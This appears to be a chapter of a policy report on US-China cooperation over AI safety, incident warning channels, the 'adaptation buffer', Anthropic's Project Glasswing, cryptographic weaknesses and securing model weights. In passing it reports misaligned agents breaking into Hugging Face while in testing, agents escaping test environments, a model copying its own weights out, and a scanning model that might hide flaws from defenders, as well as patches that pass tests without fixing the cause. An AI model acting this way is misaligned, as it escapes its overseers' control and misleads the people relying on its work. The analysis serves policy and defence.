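A state can also reduce the danger from a rival's AI by helping the rival make it safer. If Chinese developers lost control of a powerful system, it could spread through American networks as easily as Chinese ones, and criminals who stole a Chinese model could use it against banks anywhere. The United States and China therefore each have a selfish reason to want the other's AI to be safe. But a method that makes a model more reliable can also make it more useful to an army, and a government that warns its rival about a runaway system admits that it has lost control of one.

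Whether to share safety knowledge depends on the size of these effects. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a safety method would cut the chance that a Chinese system does $1 trillion of damage in the United States next year from 3 per cent to 2 per cent. Sharing it would reduce expected American losses by $10 billion. If American officials valued each month of their lead over China at $4 billion, they should share the method even at the loss of one month, but not three. This calculation assumes that China would use the method only to reduce risk, but in the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a state sometimes responds to better safety research by deploying a more powerful system.

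### What can rivals safely share?

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, identify four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The work might advance AI in general, or help the rival more than one's own side. It might expose other secrets, such as the weak points of a power grid. It might also let the rival do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software. They conclude that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and on protocols (agreed procedures and standards) than on shared infrastructure or on evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves.

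They compare only the risks, so the easiest kinds of cooperation may not be the most valuable. The table below adds rough judgements about the benefits.

| What a state could share | Benefit to common safety | Help to the rival's capability | What else it could reveal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warnings of incidents in progress | High, if they arrive in time to stop a runaway agent | Low | That the sender has lost control, and roughly what its system can do |
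| Reports on the causes of past incidents | Medium: others can avoid the same mistake | Usually low | Gaps in the sender's monitoring |
| Evaluation methods | Medium: developers can find faults before release | Low for tests of honesty, higher for tests of hacking | Ways to get the best performance from a model |
| Security practice | High for models that developers keep closed | Low | Weaknesses in the sender's own defences |
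| Alignment techniques | Possibly the highest, since they deal with the cause of misbehaviour | Often high | Training methods |

Evaluation methods can help a rival because testers, to find out how dangerous a model could be, look for ways to bring out its best performance. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This greatly improved results on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some reasoning models. A good test of a dangerous skill also lets anyone trying to develop that skill measure their progress. Rivals could avoid most of these risks by sharing the software that runs the tests, or tests for false and biased answers, while keeping the questions about weapons and hacking private.

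Some sharing already happens through publication. Moonshot could read the published British and American findings on Kimi K3's weak safeguards, yet its next model still refused none of the British testers' hacking tasks. The company may have lacked time to respond, but the result suggests that developers do not always fix faults they know about.

Security is a more promising subject. Countries already develop common standards for encryption equipment while keeping their own systems secret, and Bucknall and colleagues think they could do the same for protecting model weights. Outsiders might be able to check a laboratory's defences without seeing the weights, much as nuclear inspectors check stores of uranium. Such standards would not protect models whose weights the developer publishes, as Moonshot does. They would also make it harder for American spies to see what Chinese laboratories were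 building, and some American officials might think that loss outweighs the benefit.

Alignment techniques are the hardest case because they can also make a rival's models more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. This makes harmful answers less common, but it also makes the model better at doing what its users want, which is why companies adopted it widely. Sharing a method for detecting a model's hidden aims would carry less risk, because it would not make the model better at its work. Bucknall and colleagues likewise see fewer risks in cooperating on tests of the systems that monitor and restrain AI than on tests of the models themselves.

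Rivals could adopt the same definition of an AI incident and the same reporting rules without sharing a laboratory or giving each other access to their models. A common definition would be useful because existing public databases of AI incidents rely on news articles and miss whatever companies keep to themselves. However, Bucknall and colleagues report that states and companies often use standard-setting to advance their own interests, though the most influential standards bodies still work well.

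### The locks on nuclear warheads

The United States faced a similar choice over permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. President Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962, amid fears that a rogue officer or an ally's troops might use one. A Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders would have been just as dangerous to Americans, so the United States shared the basic design with the Soviet Union. It did so partly through a public speech that December, in which John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks.

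Bucknall and colleagues draw on *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), in which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied this and later cases. Both sides could see the benefit of preventing an accidental war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information about the weapons. Soviet engineers could build their own version from the general idea, so they did not have to trust American equipment. Ding argues that more complex safety technology is harder to transfer because engineers have to pass on practical know-how by working together, which requires trust.

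Later American governments were less willing to share. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Clinton administration had withheld the locks from China in the early 1990s because it feared teaching the Chinese too much about American weapons. The Bush administration considered offering them to Pakistan after 2001 but held back for the same reason. Pakistani officials, for their part, worried that American locks might contain a secret switch for disabling their warheads. China has similar suspicions about back doors in Nvidia's chips.

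The comparison with AI fails in three ways. Alignment work often makes a model more useful, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. The Americans also had a working lock to explain, while nobody yet has a reliable way to align a frontier model. And the lock stopped unauthorised people from using a weapon that had no aims of its own, so its closest counterpart in AI is protection against theft and misuse rather than a cure for misalignment.

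Ownership and incentives also differ. The US government controlled its nuclear secrets, but private companies hold most of the unpublished knowledge about frontier models and may not want competitors to have it. Soviet leaders had good reason to want tighter control over their own officers, and a lock did not slow their weapons programme. A Chinese company that adopted American safety tests that took months could lose customers to one that did not. The precedent is therefore most useful for simple information that a rival can apply by itself, such as a list of ways agents have escaped from test environments.

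### The first talks and why they lapsed

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the delegations were poorly matched because the United States sent technical experts, led by White House and State Department officials, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that the two governments also had different aims, with Beijing seeing the talks mainly as a way to steady relations, as earlier talks on climate change had done, and Washington treating them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

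That November in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new round of talks, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The promise was easy to make because neither president had an obvious reason to want AI to control that decision, and it placed no requirements on AI companies. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

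Trump and Xi revived the talks in Beijing in May 2026, this time with trade negotiators in charge. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai consider this practical because the trade teams meet often and know each other. The scholars expect the dialogue to lean towards export controls and the governance of AI models. But the dialogue could suffer when trade talks go badly, and a warning about a runaway agent should not have to wait for a tariff settlement.

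### The September summit and the incident channel

By the time Xi visited Washington in late September, AI agents had attacked Hugging Face and several American executives had called for slower development. The two teams had held more talks on AI shortly before the visit, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes as candid and constructive. The leaders then agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold the next round of dialogue in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical, but the White House refers to "Super Intelligence" where China's State Council refers to AI.

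The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The memorandum could matter for AI as well, because generals might learn of an intrusion by a military laboratory's AI agents before anyone in the AI channel did. Xi said at the summit that AI must develop under human control. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) notes that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.

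Soon after the summit, Trump publicly rejected calls to work with China on AI safety. He had already said during the visit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A president could reasonably want incident warnings without joint research, because a warning gives up almost none of the country's lead, while joint research might give up a good deal of it. But a warning channel works better if its users already know each other. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency arises.

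Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further than Trump in November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This could be the riskier kind of sharing, depending on which tests the officials described. They would reveal little by comparing how long each country tests a model or who decides whether it passes, but much more by showing how American testers get a model to break into a network.

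### What would make a warning useful?

Two days before the leaders met again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

How well incident warnings work depends largely on which incidents governments report. OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations about misaligned agents. Officials might start to ignore the alerts if every such case went through a line between governments. But if governments had to report only catastrophes, one could stay silent while a smaller incident grew into a catastrophe. One possible rule is that a government sends a warning whenever an agent reaches systems in the other country without permission and its operators cannot confirm that they have stopped it.

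The warning could be short. If American AI agents had broken into a Chinese ministry, the ministry would need to know which accounts and network addresses they were using, what they were looking for and how to shut them out, but not how they had escaped from the laboratory. The Americans would still reveal that they had lost control of the agents, but the ministry might discover the break-in anyway and, without a warning, would have reason to suspect a deliberate attack.

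An early warning is also more convincing than a later denial. A spy agency would rarely help its target end an operation that was still going well, so a government that helps its rival stop an incident gives evidence that the incident was an accident. The evidence is not conclusive, because an agency might sacrifice a minor operation to protect a more important one.

Speed is the main difficulty. OpenAI's staff did not know for several days what their agents were doing at Hugging Face, and a government cannot pass on a warning it has not received. American companies still largely decide for themselves when to report worrying behaviour. An incident channel between governments therefore needs both the United States and China to require their developers to report serious incidents to them quickly.

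### The November meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI.

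This would go well beyond the Lima pledge, which covered only nuclear weapons, but its meaning is uncertain. In an interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would require a person to take part each time a defensive system shot down a drone, while under the second an automated cyberattack might not count as major. Both versions leave open whether the human must have time to think and how one country would check what the other's armed forces do.

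In the same week, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent insisted that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, and called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A country can warn its rival about accidents and still refuse to sell it chips, but China has less reason to be generous in safety talks if it gets nothing in return.

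### What China wants from cooperation

Chinese officials describe safety and development as parts of the same task. When the foreign ministry announced the new dialogue in May, its spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two countries should work together to "promote the development and improve the governance of AI", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Beijing can accept this kind of cooperation much more easily than a slowdown because, as its response to Amodei's essay showed, it suspects that American calls for pacing are meant to hold China back.

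That suspicion does not apply to a shared definition of incidents or a hotline for incident warnings, because neither would delay Chinese developers. It could return if the two countries agreed on safety standards and Washington then used them to keep Chinese models out of foreign markets. American officials would have the same worry if China proposed standards that suited its own companies.

Chinese experts are more hopeful than the exchange over pacing might suggest. An essay from Fudan University (2026) calls the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press in September that working-level talks and crisis mechanisms could make stability more durable than personal diplomacy between the two leaders. Both fit the view that AI talks are partly a way to steady the whole relationship,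 though Chinese scholars commenting on a summit also have good reasons to sound positive about it.

China also appears to worry about AI safety for its own sake. Its 2025 governance framework lists loss of control among the dangers, and policy analysts thought in July 2026 that Beijing might tighten its rules on open-weight models. Bucknall and colleagues mention voluntary safety commitments that a think tank under China's industry ministry organised and a first group of 17 companies signed in 2024. As in the United States, voluntary promises are weak evidence of what companies do, but they give officials from the two countries something specific to compare.

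Researchers have stayed in contact while contact between governments has started and stopped. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have co-authored with Chinese scientists more often than with those of any other foreign country, although they write most of their safety papers without foreign partners. At a meeting in Venice, Western and Chinese academics singled out verification methods as a subject for joint work. Such contacts could help build the trust that Ding considers necessary for sharing complex technology, but academics rarely have access to the models or incident records that frontier companies keep secret.

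Chips remain the hardest issue for the official talks. Brookings lists how chips relate to the dialogue as one of the issues the two governments need to settle, along with open models and China's access to American models. Beijing may see little point in discussing anything else if Washington keeps chips off the agenda. But if Washington includes them, China could offer safety measures in exchange for chips, and both sides might hold back useful measures to trade later. Keeping the incident channel out of that bargaining would at least protect the part of the relationship that requires the smallest concessions from each side.

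## Defences that reduce harm from AI that has already spread

Some researchers want governments to put less effort into stopping AI capabilities from spreading and more into preparing for when they do, because a hotline between Washington and Beijing cannot protect a hospital from a criminal who has already downloaded a capable model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) presents such preparation as a complement to limits on what models can do, and defines resilience as a society's capacity to adapt. Preparation seems to avoid many of the conflicts between the three goals. A hospital that fixes security flaws in its software becomes harder for criminals, runaway AI agents and foreign spies to break into, and no AI developer has to slow down.

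### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that a government trying to keep a fixed AI ability from criminals for good has to watch more people and machines each year, because developers can reproduce that ability more cheaply. The ability might be helping a novice attack the power grid, for example. Watching the frontier is easier because the best model at any time is very expensive to build, so a government can concentrate on a few huge data centres. Toner compares the spread of a fixed ability to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land because soil contains traces of the metal. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that nuclear controls were enormously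 costly even though enriched uranium is a real physical bottleneck.

Toner proposes instead using what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. During the buffer, officials know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. They can gain more time by delaying the release of open equivalents, which Toner supports for a limited time, or by forecasting a dangerous capability before it arrives.

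Anthropic released Mythos 5 around 9 June 2026, for example, and in early November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched its hacking skill in AISI's tests. The buffer for that level of skill was therefore about five months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for Epoch AI, uses a different measure and gives a slightly longer estimate.

Suppose that, on the day of its release, Mythos 5 found a serious flaw in a popular program. According to *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), maintainers (the people who look after a program's code) take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Anthropic's models, and the software industry usually gives users about 45 days to install a patch before anyone publishes details of the flaw. The table shows how much it matters when the maintainers get the report.

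| Step | Report arrives after one month | Report arrives after four months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model finds the flaw | 9 June | 9 June |
| Maintainers receive the report | 9 July | 9 October |
| They release a patch | 23 July | 23 October |
| Users have had 45 days to install it | 6 September | 7 December |

In the first case, users are ready two months before criminals can download K3.1 Pro, and in the second, users are ready a month after. Restrictions on access can also use up the buffer. When Anthropic switched Mythos 5 off in June to comply with the Commerce Department's directive, defenders lost access for nearly three weeks, about an eighth of the buffer.

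Toner does not promise that the buffer will be long enough. Several new threats could arrive together. Somebody could also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

### Project Glasswing

Differential access means giving defenders a capability before other people get it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the best available test of the idea. It began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic withheld the model from the public because it thought nobody had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, the project started with twelve major technology partners and later added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access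 to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its programme for vetted security professionals to create three levels of access.

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than ten thousand software flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, and a way to exploit it to forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. A criminal could have used forged certificates to put up a fake bank site that looked legitimate.

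Fixing the flaws went much more slowly, at least in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of 97 patches (email by Coopersmith, 2026, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). The patched share had doubled, from 6 to 12 per cent, but reports were arriving at about 149 a week and patches at about 23. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic sent nothing more. The true backlog is smaller because some reports are wrong. Anthropic sent more than 3,000 reports without having an outside security firm check them.

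*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a lower count of fixes. In the ledger that Anthropic publishes alongside its totals, Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. According to *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), the 629 includes every patch that Anthropic knows maintainers have released, whether or not they answered its report, while the 217 covers only entries with the status "fixed". Neither number includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repaired in their own products. The larger figure, though still low, is the better guide to progress on open-source software.

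### Why repairs fall behind

Someone has to confirm that a flaw is real, write a patch that breaks nothing else and persuade users to install it. By October, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and reviewed only about 6,000. It began sending unchecked reports to projects that agreed to receive them, which moved much of the checking to the maintainers. Some maintainers had already asked the company in the spring to slow down.

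The experience of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on a vast number of devices, illustrates this burden. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that of 34 Anthropic findings published by the project, its maintainers rejected 19, rated six low in severity and had yet to judge nine. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest, but maintainers elsewhere also think Claude exaggerates the severity of its findings. In one analysis that Cornelißen cites, Claude rated 91.5 per cent of its findings high or critical, while maintainers gave 51.3 per cent those ratings.

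Anthropic is also only one source of reports. VulnCheck counted 93,450 newly published flaws from all sources by 9 November. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, 2026) put the year's total above 100,000 by mid-November.

AI can help repair software flaws, though less than it can help find them. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complicated flaws. The models seldom closed every known route of attack without changing how the program behaved. They often fixed only some of the faulty code, or added a check that passed the tests but left the cause in place. Six difficult cases are weak evidence about routine ones, and both companies have since released better models. But a careless patch is worse than a slow one if it convinces a maintainer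 that the problem is fixed.

Patching flaws depends more on who owns the code than on how good the model is. In the first three weeks of a product that Anthropic sells to businesses, customers used a weaker Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says this was largely because they were fixing their own code. A five-month buffer was enough for Mozilla, which has paid engineers and can update its users' browsers directly, but it was far too short for many volunteer projects. Giving those projects more flaw-finding AI would add to their backlog of reports, whereas paying people to check reports and write patches would reduce it.

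The low overall rate would matter less if maintainers repaired the flaws that criminals are most likely to use. VulnCheck has found evidence of real attacks on only two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic, and concludes that the danger was overstated. It is too early to tell whether that is right, because criminals have had open weights as capable as Mythos 5 only since November. Duplicate reports are more worrying, because many of them probably mean that somebody else had found the same flaw, and the next person to find it may not report it. Anthropic's ledger listed two duplicates on 8 September and 1,670 on 2 November.

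### Weaknesses in cryptography

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so patching a single program will not remove them. The companies told the US government first and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They see no immediate threat to the public.

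The remedy is to switch to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer standards that use different mathematics to resist future quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than intended. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged the owners of the most sensitive American networks to switch faster. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that being able to replace an algorithm quickly now matters more than trusting any particular one.

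Secrecy about a cryptographic weakness hinders defenders less than secrecy about a software bug. A bank can adopt a new encryption standard without knowing what is wrong with the old one, whereas a maintainer has to find a bug to fix it. The details would still help the bank decide which systems to move first. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) describes the speculation that arose without them, including fears that the banking system was days or weeks from being exposed. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two very common kinds of encryption, needed replacing.

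### Who gains while the public waits?

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies and the administration had been discussing the problem privately since the summer. The NSA defends American networks but also breaks foreign codes, so it could use such a weakness to read other countries' messages until they switched, and would then have a reason to delay the warning. Cryptographers have long distrusted the NSA for this reason. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Silence at NIST, panic on X* points out that the NSA has nevertheless been the most useful source of technical information, because the civilian agency in charge of the standards has barely commented.

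Nobody has published evidence that the NSA exploited the discovery. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken any encryption, though they thought they might with enough computing power, and the NSA issued its warning sooner than they had expected. The early warning suggests that the NSA was not keeping the discovery secret for its own use. But withholding a flaw can cause harm, as it did in an earlier case. The NSA built a hacking tool on a Windows flaw that it had not reported to Microsoft. The tool leaked in 2017, and attackers used it in the WannaCry outbreak, which disrupted British hospitals.

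Delay also does irreversible harm. Adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them one day, as the NSA itself warned, so anything sent under a weak standard during the silence may remain exposed. But rivals would learn from a public warning that there is a weakness to look for. How long silence is worthwhile depends on how soon they would find it anyway. If a hostile state had a 5 per cent chance of finding it each month, its chance over five months would be about 23 per cent. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that such discoveries are not especially rare. A sensible compromise would be to set a short deadline for advising everyone to switch, keep the methods secret for longer, and include an agency that does no spying in the decision.

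The administration also asked the companies to pause this line of research, partly because some officials feared China would steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies did so. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that looking for weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Officials trying to protect the American lead therefore disagreed with companies trying to prepare the public about whether the research should continue.

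### Biology takes longer

The human body cannot be updated like software, so biological threats require different defences. Toner lists screening orders of synthetic DNA, monitoring for outbreaks, stockpiling protective equipment and developing medicines that work against many pathogens. She offers these as a sketch and says she is not an expert in the field.

These defences take very different amounts of time to put in place. A company that makes DNA can start checking orders against a list of dangerous sequences fairly quickly, although a criminal can look for a supplier that does not screen. Masks can be stored for years. A network that can spot an unfamiliar disease takes longer to build because it needs laboratories, trained staff and agreements with hospitals. Vaccines take longer still. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators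 in Britain and the United States authorised the first fully tested vaccines that December. That was exceptionally fast, but eleven months is about twice as long as the 2026 buffer for hacking, and it does not include the time it took to vaccinate people.

Biological defence therefore depends mainly on what a country builds before it knows which pathogen it will face. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for one capability, helping novices make known pathogens. She cited OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of this. If open-weight models trail the leading models in biology by roughly as much as they do in hacking, that buffer has probably ended. Attackers still need materials, equipment and practical skill, so the danger arrives less suddenly than it does with software. That gives governments some extra time, but also makes it easy to put the work off.

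### Protecting model weights

Defenders lose their head start if somebody steals the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, 2024) describes 38 ways to attack a developer and five levels of protection.

| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making an opportunistic attempt |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders |
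| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

Level 3 security would stop most criminals from stealing a hacking model, but keeping a lead over China requires level 4 or 5. The RAND researchers thought companies would need government help to reach level 5.

It is hard to tell how close companies have come. VandeHei writes that they secure and police themselves. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced protections designed to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not the most sophisticated state attackers. The December statement reports tighter security around both companies' most capable models but doesn't specify a security level.

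In 2025, Anthropic limited how fast data can leave the computers that hold its models' weights. Suppose a model takes up 2 terabytes. A thief who can send out 10 megabytes a second needs a little over two days to copy it. If the limit is 100 kilobytes a second, copying takes about 230 days, which gives staff far longer to notice. The limit works equally well against a model that tries to copy itself out. It doesn't protect a discovery that fits on a few pages, so theft of cryptography research would be harder to prevent than theft of a model.

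Strict security slows research because staff have to wait for permission, work on isolated machines and do without some convenient software. Suppose it slows a company by 5 per cent, or 0.6 months of progress a year, and that theft would give a rival an eight-month lead. Judged by the lead alone, the precautions are worthwhile if they cut the annual chance of theft by more than 7.5 percentage points. If they slow the company by 20 per cent, they have to cut that chance by more than 30 points. The early levels of security are therefore easy to justify, but the last is much harder to justify unless the company also counts the harm that criminals or a runaway model could do.

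### Defensive tools that can attack

The same model can serve a maintainer or a thief, so differential access depends on choosing the users. But each new user adds an account that somebody could hijack. If each partner had a 0.1 per cent chance a month of letting an intruder in, the monthly chance of at least one intrusion would be about 1 per cent with twelve partners and about 18 per cent with 200. A narrow programme protects the secret, but it leaves out the water utilities and small hospitals that most need help. Developers can ease this problem by giving small organisations finished patches, or a service that scans their code, without direct use of the model.

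Chinese and American government agencies use much of the same open-source software, so patching a flaw protects both governments and stops American spies from exploiting it. Patching gives a rival little reason to retaliate compared with chip controls or threats of sabotage. A country that depends heavily on computers will usually gain more from safer software than it loses in espionage, though the intelligence agency that has to give up the flaw may disagree.

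### Do these defences work against misaligned AI?

Some defences against human attackers also hinder AI systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had to exploit weaknesses in its systems, as human hackers would have. Strong passwords, isolated networks and quick security patches obstruct both. Screening DNA orders would also make it harder for an AI system to buy a pathogen.

The buffer itself gives much less protection against a misaligned frontier model. It exists because criminals get a capability months after the leading developers do, but such a model has its full abilities inside the developer's own network from the start. OpenAI's agents, for example, were still in testing when they attacked. Toner says her argument does not cover AI takeover, because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

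Defenders may also rely on the system they need protection from. If banks, maintainers and government agencies all search their code with one model, and that model has learned to hide certain flaws, they will all wrongly conclude that their code is free of those flaws. Using models from several developers, as CNAS advises for sensitive government work, would reduce this danger. So would having people check a random sample of the code, but those who could do this are already struggling to keep up with the reports.

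## Choosing a mix of policies when forecasts disagree

Two officials with the same goals can still disagree about what to do first because they expect different futures. Suppose that delaying new models for longer tests would cost $50 billion, and would prevent $500 billion of damage if the models turned out to be dangerously misaligned. The delay is worth its cost if the chance of dangerous misalignment is above 10 per cent. An official who puts that chance at 3 per cent will oppose the delay, and one who puts it at 30 per cent will support it, even though they agree on the cost and the potential damage.

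Four forecasts account for much of the disagreement over priorities. The first is how powerful AI will become. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, expects AI's influence on geopolitics to depend on how the technology develops. A short lead could be decisive if AI soon reached superintelligence, but if progress levelled off, a country would gain more from using AI widely. The second is how easily a follower can catch up, which determines how long chip controls and secrecy can preserve a lead. The third is whether China is racing, because if it is not, the United States can slow down without losing its lead. The fourth is how hard AI will be to control. People who expect this to be very hard see less value in any lead.

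### Eight possible worlds

Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who has built AI systems for the US government, wrote *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) for Foreign Affairs. The essay arranges the forecasts about AI's power, catching up and China in a grid. Each of the three questions has two possible answers, which gives eight possible worlds.

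| World | Superintelligence within reach? | Catching up easy? | China racing? | Main advice for the United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Consider a crash programme, tighten export controls as far as possible and talk to China about loss of control |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | Protect the lead, slow down for safety and give allies secure access |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Race defensively and strengthen defences against cyber, biological and other attacks |
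| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Consider holding back, or use a brief lead to build defences |
| 5 | No | No | Yes | Fund long-term research and industry, and get AI into wide use early |
| 6 | No | No | No | Concentrate on safety, accountability and shared prosperity |
| 7 | No | Yes | Yes | Spread American systems abroad, perhaps by publishing safe versions |
| 8 | No | Yes | No | Make American and allied systems the world's default |

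Sullivan and Feldman think some priorities hold in most of these worlds. The United States will need chips, data centres and electricity, along with advanced manufacturing, basic research and skilled people. It will also need to manage AI's risks, work with allies and persuade other countries to use American systems. The value of export controls depends much more on the forecast. They are most useful where catching up is hard, but in World Seven they might even hinder the spread of American technology without stopping China from copying it.

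A government using the grid would choose the world it considers most likely and test each policy against that world. It would then hedge against the worlds where it was most vulnerable, such as World One, even if it thought them unlikely. Intelligence agencies would watch for signs that the forecast was wrong, such as rivals copying new capabilities faster than expected.

The evidence as of late 2026 fits World Three best. AI is helping to speed up its own development, and Chinese models are only about two to eight months behind. But China has far less compute, so catching up could become harder, and Beijing may care more about using AI widely than about reaching superintelligence first. A government that planned only for World Three would therefore be overconfident.

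The grid does not include a question about how hard AI is to control. Sullivan and Feldman suggest that one might distinguish beneficial from dangerous superintelligence once it was clearly within reach, but that may be too late. In World One, they consider both a crash programme and an agreement with China on restraint, and a government could hardly choose between them without a view on how hard AI is to control.

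### Four scenarios and the case for a halt

Barnett and Scher (2025), who work at MIRI, worry most about losing control of AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they say they expect that superintelligence, if anyone builds it soon, will probably escape human control and cause extinction. They compare four scenarios by the risk of loss of control, misuse, war and "lock-in", in which the world gets stuck with something harmful, such as a lasting global dictatorship.

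| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work, then stop it together | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | The US government races to superintelligence and tries to control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Companies continue with little government involvement | High | High | Medium | Medium |
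| Threat of Sabotage | Rivals slow AI down by threatening each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher reject the national project because so much would have to go right. They list seven challenges, including keeping the lead, avoiding war, building an aligned system and preventing a power grab at home. If the project had an independent 80 per cent chance of meeting each challenge, it would have only a 21 per cent chance of meeting all seven. They expect the light-touch approach to end in theft or open release of dangerous models, and doubt that defences could keep up with biological weapons. Like other critics of MAIM, they doubt that threats of sabotage would stay stable.

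The remaining option is a halt, which they think might have to last decades because alignment could take that long. Their immediate request is for an "off switch" rather than an immediate halt. This would consist of the laws, institutions and technical means to stop dangerous AI work if governments decide to. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would restrict research on better algorithms as well as compute. It says a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

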